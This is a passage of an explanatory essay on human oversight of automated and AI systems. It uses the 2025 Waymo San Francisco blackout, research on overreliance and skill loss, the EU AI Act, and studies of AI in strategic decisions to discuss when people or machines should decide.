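The motivation of the people overseeing an AI also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation left almost a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars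 added to the congestion.

The timeline below draws on Waymo's (2026) filing answering the state regulator's questions, the city's response in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
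| 14:20 | The first firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for others |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
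| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo classed as needing outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops, but somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figures do not show how often its cars failed at dark signals.

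Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the 2 hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many because its staff were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension did not move cars that were already stuck.

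### Waymo's account and its critics

Judging by Waymo's account, the backlog caused the problem, though experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the phone connection between the cars and the remote assistants. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble.

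Smith suspects that poor queue management made the delays worse. He has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting, prioritising and reassigning requests. Some stalled cars were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately can easily get this order wrong.

Waymo called the event a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. She considered it a gray swan at most. Waymo had also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

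The records mostly support the critics. By Waymo's figures, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Firefighters had already moved one car at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. This weakens the argument Waymo could make that its cars had coped with dark signals all afternoon.

Waymo was slow to disclose the full extent of the problem. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company refused on 9 January to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March it apologised but still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

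Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This second change reduces human involvement, which may well be right in this shock because the human check was the bottleneck. Its safety depends on how often assistants had stopped cars from making mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell, because none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

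### When everyone asks for help at once

An invented example shows how quickly a reserve of staff can run out. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each request takes two minutes of an assistant's time. If each car makes one request every *T* minutes, the number of assistants it needs is

1,000 × 2 / *T*.

On a normal day, each car sends a request for help once every 100 minutes, which keeps 20 people busy. During a blackout, the rate rises to once every 5 minutes, and handling the requests takes 400 people.

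Suppose the company has 40 people on duty. On normal days requests arrive independently, so the number of busy assistants varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A staff of 40 would look like more than enough for years. In the blackout, 40 people can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 50 minutes. In that time, a car drives for 3 minutes, gets help for 2 and waits for 45. At any moment, about 900 cars are stopped and waiting.

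A shock that gives many machines the same problem can leave people with more cases than they can handle. A bank may have enough loan officers for the applications its model refers to them in an ordinary week, but a lockdown can make the model uncertain about most applicants on the same day. Pooling staff across cities or branches does not help when the shock reaches all of them.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). If each request took two minutes, as in the example, the assistants could handle one request per car about every 86 minutes. The true time per request may be much shorter, so this estimate does not show that Waymo is understaffed on a normal day.

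### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why handovers go badly even when there are enough people. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, she noted that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them. These designers still leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails.

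Automation also makes those tasks harder. Operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it, and they lose track of its current state, which they need to know to act quickly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which very little happens. When operators take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

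She pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running the plants manually, which later operators would not have done. Automated systems that seldom need human help may therefore require the most investment in operator training. This conclusion is unwelcome to a company that automated its ordering to save money, because the company sees the savings every week but doesn't notice the loss of skill until a crisis.

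### Overreliance and lost skill

People can also stop checking advice that is usually right. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated correctly 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 80 and 20 percent of the time. Experience helped, but not enough to make the radiologists a reliable check. In a shock, more of the machine's advice may be wrong, so habitually trusting it would do more harm.

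Skill can decline as well. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

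The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study's design can't show what caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even the later examinations that used AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below the earlier rate without AI. Since AI usually raises detection, something besides lost skill was probably involved. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill.

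Research on pilots shows more clearly which skills fade first. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental skills people need most in a shock: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

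### When lost skill makes referral pointless

The earlier example of deferral assumed that the person's skill stays the same. In it, the machine loses 1 on a normal day and 50 on a shock day, the person loses 2 and 30, and 14 percent of alarms are real. Suppose lack of practice raises the person's loss on a shock day from 30 to 45.

| After an alarm | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Machine decides | 7.8 |
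| Practised person decides | 5.9 |
| Unpractised person decides | 8.0 |

Referring cases to the unpractised person no longer reduces the average loss, even if referral costs nothing. It would reduce the loss again if more than one alarm in six were real, which would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 4. A company mainly concerned about its worst days might still refer cases, because doing so would lower the average loss on the worst 1 percent of days from 50 to 46.

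Practice could also restore the benefit. Suppose the person keeps their skill by deciding all orders on one ordinary day in 20. The person loses 1 more than the machine on such days, so practice adds about 0.05 a day to the average loss. Referral to a practised person lowers the average loss by about 0.11 a day, which more than offsets this. However, the calculation assumes that practice on ordinary days prepares people for a shock, which is doubtful.

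### Drills and practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator where manual control was impossible. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she argued for teaching general strategies instead of set responses.

Experiments with pilots support her argument. In 2013 Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they were in regular training, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to handle faults in a simulator. The group that practised with varied, unpredictable scenarios later did better in a surprise test. Both studies were small and involved people with a well-defined job, so they are only moderate evidence about supermarkets or banks.

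After the blackout, Koopman proposed that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials. San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, to require emergency plans and joint exercises, some on the road. The commission's *Track 1A Decision*, proposed in September 2026, deals with permits, exemptions and airports instead.

A useful drill would test the organisation's capacity as well as individual skill. An exercise with five stalled cars would have shown that Waymo's assistants could answer questions about dark traffic signals, but it would not have revealed the queue of requests.

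### Spare staff and staged withdrawal

Cummings wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. But keeping 400 people on duty to do the work of 20 would be very expensive. Trained employees on call would cost less, but they might arrive too late or be caught in the same blackout.

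The alternative is to reduce the demand for help. In the invented example, 40 people can support 100 cars without the queue growing, so the company would need to park the other 900 in safe places. It would have to start early, while most cars can still move.

Waymo tried an early withdrawal in a storm on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Some cars still got stuck, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes. The storm had also been forecast, unlike the substation fire.

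Staging can help with a single handover too. International rules for some automated driving systems require the car to warn the driver and keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop, unless the danger is immediate. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have needed more than ten seconds, so the car still needs a safe fallback if nobody responds.

### Authority to act without approval

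During the blackout, firefighters on the spot could see which car to move, but they might first have had to reach someone at Waymo who could release it. Giving local people authority in advance removes that delay. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

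The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Cars with empty batteries cannot move when ordered to leave, so cities still need people who can tow them.

People given authority can also do harm when they are wrong. Authority suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving a stalled car or holding back an order for an hour. A second opinion is worth getting before an action that is hard to undo, if there is time.

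### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

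A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of what a handover needs. But they set no minimum number of staff or maximum waiting time, so they do not directly address what happens when hundreds of requests arrive at once.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle rules, and a supermarket's ordering program would not normally count as high-risk.

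## Who should decide what in unstructured strategic decisions

Someone who takes over a stalled robotaxi knows roughly how to respond: move it out of the way. But when a manufacturer's main shipping route closes, people first have to work out what kind of problem they have and what they could do about it. That involves several kinds of work, and a machine may be good at some and poor at others.

### The phases of a strategic decision

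Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt divided the decision processes they studied into three phases. In identification, people recognise that a situation calls for a decision and diagnose its causes. In development, they look for ready-made solutions or design new ones. In selection, they discard poor options, choose among the rest and, if they lack the authority to commit the organisation, get approval from someone who has it. Organisations often go back and forth between these phases. A board that rejects a plan sends its managers back to development, and a new option can change their view of the problem.

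Developing solutions probably took the most effort. Because designing a solution is expensive, organisations usually worked out only one custom-made solution in full, and compared several only when they could find them ready-made. A language model can draft a plan in minutes, so a company can now compare five plans of its own. The hard part then becomes framing the problem well and telling good plans from bad ones.

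### Recognising the problem

Software can detect that ships are late, and a language model can find reports of a closure within the hour, but this doesn't settle what the closure means for the company. It could be a transport problem (find another ship), a supply problem (find another factory) or a sales problem (decide which customers wait). A company that chooses one of these too early may carefully analyze the wrong problem.

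There is hardly any evidence on how well machines frame problems, because most experiments on AI in strategy start with a problem the researchers have already framed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) list tacit knowledge, such as a plant manager's sense that a supplier is in trouble, among the main reasons scholars give for doubting AI's foresight.

*Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) proposes dividing decisions between people and machines by type of reasoning. Machines would handle deduction, which draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, and some induction, which finds patterns in data. People would keep abduction, which forms a plausible explanation from incomplete evidence, as a doctor does in a diagnosis. Framing a business problem is mostly abduction. But the proposal is conceptual,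 and language models now produce plausible explanations easily, though these have to be tested for correctness.

### Developing options

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The study used material from a start-up competition and an accelerator, a programme that supports young companies. The models' evaluations of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists.

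However, agreement with investors does not show that either side was right. People may also rate a plan highly because it is clearly written, whether or not it would work, and language models are good at writing clearly.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp and gave the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8 to 10 percent.

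The researchers first suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. In a later version, they put more weight on which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out. If that is right, having more options mainly helps people who can already recognise a good one. A newer model than GPT-4 might give struggling owners better advice, but they would still have to choose which advice to follow.

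Extra options also take up attention. In an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, summarised in *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), managers under time pressure were given AI help. They considered more factors and felt more overloaded, but their forecasts did not improve. A company in a crisis might do better to ask a machine for three clearly different options than for thirty.

### Choosing among options

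The evidence for language models is strongest when someone else has already set out the options. Anil Doshi and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts rank business models in two studies, with 60 in each. Single evaluations by a language model were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'.

Combining evaluations works, like averaging people's forecasts, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If a model picks the better of two plans 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 evaluations is right about 85 percent of the time. Repeating the evaluation doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as always choosing the plan with more technical jargon. As with the start-up pitches, the benchmark was expert opinion, not how the businesses performed.

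Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 models on a business-school simulation in which a battery company must balance current profits against investment in a new technology. According to *BBB Benchmark*, the researchers masked identifying terms so the models would not recognise the exercise. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde report that language models outperformed people in this study. Unlike a rating, the simulation gives decisions consequences, but its designers determined in advance which strategies would succeed.

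Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde compared the predictions of language models and people on 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so no answers could have leaked. The researchers gave 19 language models 500-word summaries of the projects and asked which project in each pair would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair in both orders. The researchers gave the same summaries to 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and to three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30 projects.

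| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Neither combining several forecasters nor adding people to the AI beat the best model. The results are good evidence that some language models can compare ventures better than typical managers can, but the best model's lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The researchers identified the best of the 19 models only after seeing the results. Two Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite doing well on general tests, so a company could not have picked the best model by reputation.

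The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the managers. Their combined ranking rested on about 1,040 judgements from hundreds of people with different standards, while each model's ranking used a single standard throughout. The outcome was the money raised in one campaign, which does not show whether the company delivered its product or survived. Still, it is stronger evidence than a panel's opinion of a business plan, because people paid real money.

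### The dispute over theory and data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that better prediction of this kind will not make AI a strategist. In their view, AI is fitted to past data, whereas people can believe a causal theory that goes against the existing data and then run experiments to produce new data. They call this gap between evidence and belief a data–belief asymmetry.

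Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Other leading scientists agreed, and centuries of failed attempts seemed to support them. In 1903 *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew that December. They had treated flight as separate problems of lift, propulsion and control, so they knew what to test. LeConte's data on birds were reasonably accurate, but he was wrong to take them as evidence that a machine couldn't fly.

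One weakness of the example is that Felin and Holweg chose it with hindsight. They acknowledge picking a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right. Many other inventors also had theories, and most of them failed. The example shows that people who follow the evidence can miss a breakthrough, but it doesn't show how to recognise one beforehand.

People can reasonably test an idea without believing it will work. Suppose a design has a 1 percent chance of working, costs $1 to test and is worth $1,000 if it works. The test has an expected gain of $9, so even someone who is 99 percent sure it will fail should run it. A machine whose probability estimates follow the data could also recommend the test, provided that it includes the value of what people could learn from it.

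A language model's past data also include other people's theories. The Wrights built on Otto Lilienthal's glider experiments. Felin and Holweg would answer that recombining old ideas is different from originating a theory, but the two are hard to tell apart in people as well. One way people arrive at new theories is by finding analogies that match the structure of a problem, and Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite a 2026 study in which language models were better than people at choosing such analogies.

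Felin and Holweg wrote about models of early 2024. The Kickstarter results are evidence against the broad claim that prediction from past data has little use under business uncertainty. They don't test the narrower claim about breakthroughs, because ordinary buyers decided the outcomes and many of the products probably resembled earlier ones. The hyperinflation forecasts give the narrower claim some support, because a capable model generated a warning that a trend might break and then extended the trend. A fairer test of the narrower claim would ask people and models to propose experiments that most experts expect to fail, and then run the experiments.

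### When a machine needs authority

Even the best plan achieves nothing if nobody carries it out. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) models this problem mathematically, using the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides the other choices. For example, if the manufacturer chooses the long sea route, its sales staff have to quote later delivery dates and its finance staff have to pay for more stock in transit.

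In the model, each decision earns *α* if it is right on its own terms, and each pair of decisions earns *γ* if the two fit together. A strategist can therefore add value by choosing better or by getting people to coordinate. Human and AI strategists may differ in what it costs them to investigate a decision, how accurate their beliefs are, and how often the managers who carry out the plan agree with them.

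Let *a* be the chance that the strategist is right, *m* the chance that a manager deciding alone is right, and *ρ* the chance that the manager follows the strategist's advice. A strategist with formal authority gets the decision right with probability *a*. One who can only advise gets

*ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*,

so authority raises the chance of a right decision by (1 − *ρ*)(*a* − *m*). It matters most when the strategist knows better and managers do not listen. The invented figures below show how this could vary with the amount of data.

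| Data available | Managers follow the AI | AI right | Managers right | Right with advice only | Right with AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 62% | 60% | 60.4% | 62% |
| Some | 50% | 75% | 60% | 67.5% | 75% |
| A lot | 95% | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 90% |

Giving an AI formal authority makes the biggest difference when it has a moderate amount of data. With little data it has little to add, and with a lot its analysis is much better informed than the managers' judgment, but they already follow its advice. Gans concludes that AI may need less authority where its analysis is best, such as in organising a supply chain, than where people doubt it, such as in entering a new market.

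This conclusion depends on the assumption that managers agree with AI more when data are plentiful. Gans calls his picture of AI a caricature, and his numbers are illustrative. Oddly, he also uses the manager's confidence instead of the strategist's to value following advice. Authority can therefore have value in the model even when managers would always follow the advice anyway.

A shock can break the link between agreeing with the AI and being right. Suppose managers have learned to follow the AI 95 percent of the time, and a shock cuts its chance of being right to 40 percent while theirs stays at 60 percent. If the AI only advises, the managers' decisions are right 41 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if the AI had full authority. Keeping formal authority with people gives almost no protection if they follow the AI out of habit.

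### Who should work first

Gans's model does not include the order in which people and machines should work. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) study this in *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, using a simulation in which a human and an AI each make a series of choices. Each choice is good (1) or bad (0), and the payoff is the share of good ones. The AI covers more choices than the human. It gives equal weight to a set number of earlier choices, while the human is meant to give more weight to recent ones.

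When the tasks were separate, the AI mostly substituted for the human. The pair did best, however, when the AI had about five times as many choices as the human and the human's task was simple. When the tasks were linked, whoever went second started from the other's choices. The best results came when a strong human went first and the AI second, contrary to the common advice to let AI generate options and have a person choose. When the human who went first was weak, an AI that eventually chose at random did slightly better than one that followed its rule.

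A small example shows where these results come from. Suppose the AI makes a good choice whenever more than half of the last four choices were good, and write 1 for a good choice and 0 for a bad one. If a strong human starts with 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, every choice the AI makes is good. If a weak human starts with 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, every choice it makes is bad, and random choices would do better because half of them would be good. A real strategist or a current AI system could try an option to find out how well it works, but the AI in this example only continues the pattern it receives.

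The paper is also somewhat unclear about what the simulation did. Its formula resolves a tie between good and bad earlier choices as a good choice, but its worked example resolves ties as bad choices, and this difference directly affects the payoff. The printed formula for the human gives the most weight to the oldest choices, not the most recent.

The simulation is therefore weak evidence for always putting people first. It is more useful for showing that when one party builds on the other's work, the second inherits the first's mistakes. The Kenyan results are at least consistent with this, since owners who were already doing well benefited more from the AI's advice. A company can avoid some of the problem by having people and the machine write separate lists of options before either sees the other's.

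### When the main shipping route closes

Suppose a company makes pumps from metal castings that arrive by sea, and on Monday its main shipping route closes. Ships can take a longer route, but the castings will arrive late and the factory will run short. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work between people and machines.

| Part of the decision | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
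| Framing | The operations director, after the machine has suggested other ways to see the problem | The framing depends on what the company wants, and little evidence exists on how well machines do it |
| Options | Engineers, buyers and the machine, working separately at first | Each can think of things the others miss |
| Estimates | The machine, corrected by people who have specific new information | Staff can check estimates against outcomes, and machines apply the same standard throughout |
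| Choice | The chief executive | The choice commits money and ranks the company's goals |
| Veto | A director who did not work on the plan | People who have built a plan tend to overlook its faults |

The operations director first treats the closure as a transport problem. The machine's output shows that it could also be a design problem, and an engineer suggests welding the pump housings from steel plate instead of casting them. The company's records contain no such pump, so they are little help in predicting whether it would work. The company could learn more by building ten for $20,000. This is the kind of experiment that Felin and Holweg have in mind, and the company can run it while it deals with the shortage in other ways.

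The machine's estimate is a 40 percent chance that the route will stay closed for six months; otherwise, it will reopen within two weeks. AI has done well in forecasting contests on similar questions about a known shock, so this estimate is a sensible starting point. The logistics manager has spoken to a port agent and thinks the chance of a six-month closure is 60 percent. The costs below are invented and in millions of dollars.

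| Plan | Reopens within two weeks | Closed for six months | Expected cost at 40% | Expected cost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for ships on the longer route | 1 | 12 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Sign a one-year contract with a nearby supplier | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Fly castings in for two weeks, then decide | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

If the company considers only the first two plans, the disagreement matters, because waiting is better under the machine's estimate and the contract is better under the manager's. Flying castings in for two weeks has the lowest expected cost of the three plans whenever the chance of a long closure is between 17 and 67 percent, a range that includes both estimates. Finding this option is worth more to the company than settling which estimate is right.

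The chief executive might still make a worse choice than the machine. To limit that risk, she can accept its ranking of the plans unless she can name a fact it lacks or a goal it left out. The port agent's warning would count as such a fact, but a general feeling that the machine's estimates are too optimistic would not. If she writes down her reason for each change, the company can check later whether her changes helped.

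### Time pressure, reversibility and disagreement

People and the machine should divide control differently when there is less time. If the company has to choose a ship's route within the hour, it can't hold a meeting first. It could let the machine book freight on its own up to a limit, say $200,000, as long as the booking can be cancelled within a day. People would still set the goals and the limit, but they would have to do so beforehand. The company should also test the machine under realistic deadlines, because deadlines may have changed how one model behaved in the simulated nuclear crises.

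Unlike a cancellable booking, a one-year contract is something the company cannot easily get out of, so the machine should not be able to sign it, and the director with the veto should have time to study it. If the director does not respond within a set time, the booking can go ahead but the contract should wait. If waiting could lose the deal, for example because the nearby supplier will sell its capacity to a competitor by Friday, the company needs a second director who can approve the contract.

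Gans suggests something similar in *AI as strategist*, an article for managers. When a company chooses among proven supply-chain technologies, AI might make the choice, and people could veto it if it conflicted with values that are hard to quantify. People would keep decisions such as setting the company's vision. This is a sensible starting point, but it depends on people recognizing early enough which kind of decision they face. For example, a choice between two suppliers may look technical until someone learns that one of them mistreats its workers.

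Disagreement about goals calls for more human involvement, even when time is short. Suppose the factory has enough castings for only 600 of the 1,000 pumps its customers ordered. Hospitals ordered some of the pumps, and dealers, who pay more, ordered the rest. The machine calculates that supplying hospitals first would reduce profit by $1.5 million. The sales director wants to supply the dealers and the founder wants to supply the hospitals. A more accurate forecast might change that estimate to $1.3 million, but it would not settle whether the hospitals should come first.

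If nobody sets an order of priority among customers, the machine will still apply one, perhaps one implied by past sales. The board could set the order in a quiet month, when customers aren't pressing for pumps. The order would have to allow for exceptions, since a hospital with a full storeroom may need a pump less than a dealer supplying a flooded town does.

### Accuracy, values and accountability

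Even perfect predictions of every plan's results wouldn't settle who should bear the losses or who should answer for the choice. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be natural persons. Shareholders can remove a director and sometimes sue one, but can't do either to a language model. This is a reason to keep a person responsible for the contract with the nearby supplier, even if the machine would choose better.

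To be accountable in more than name, a chief executive needs time to study the machine's plan, access to the assumptions behind it, and the power to reject it without having to prove the machine wrong. If she has five minutes to approve a plan she cannot question, she takes the blame for a decision that the machine in effect made. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

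Companies may not divide decisions along these lines. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, expect AI to enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure. Starting there makes sense for accuracy, because a company can check a forecast of freight costs within weeks. But it could also lead the company to favour goals that the machine can measure. The pump maker will know its freight savings within a month, but may take years to notice that hospitals no longer trust it to deliver.
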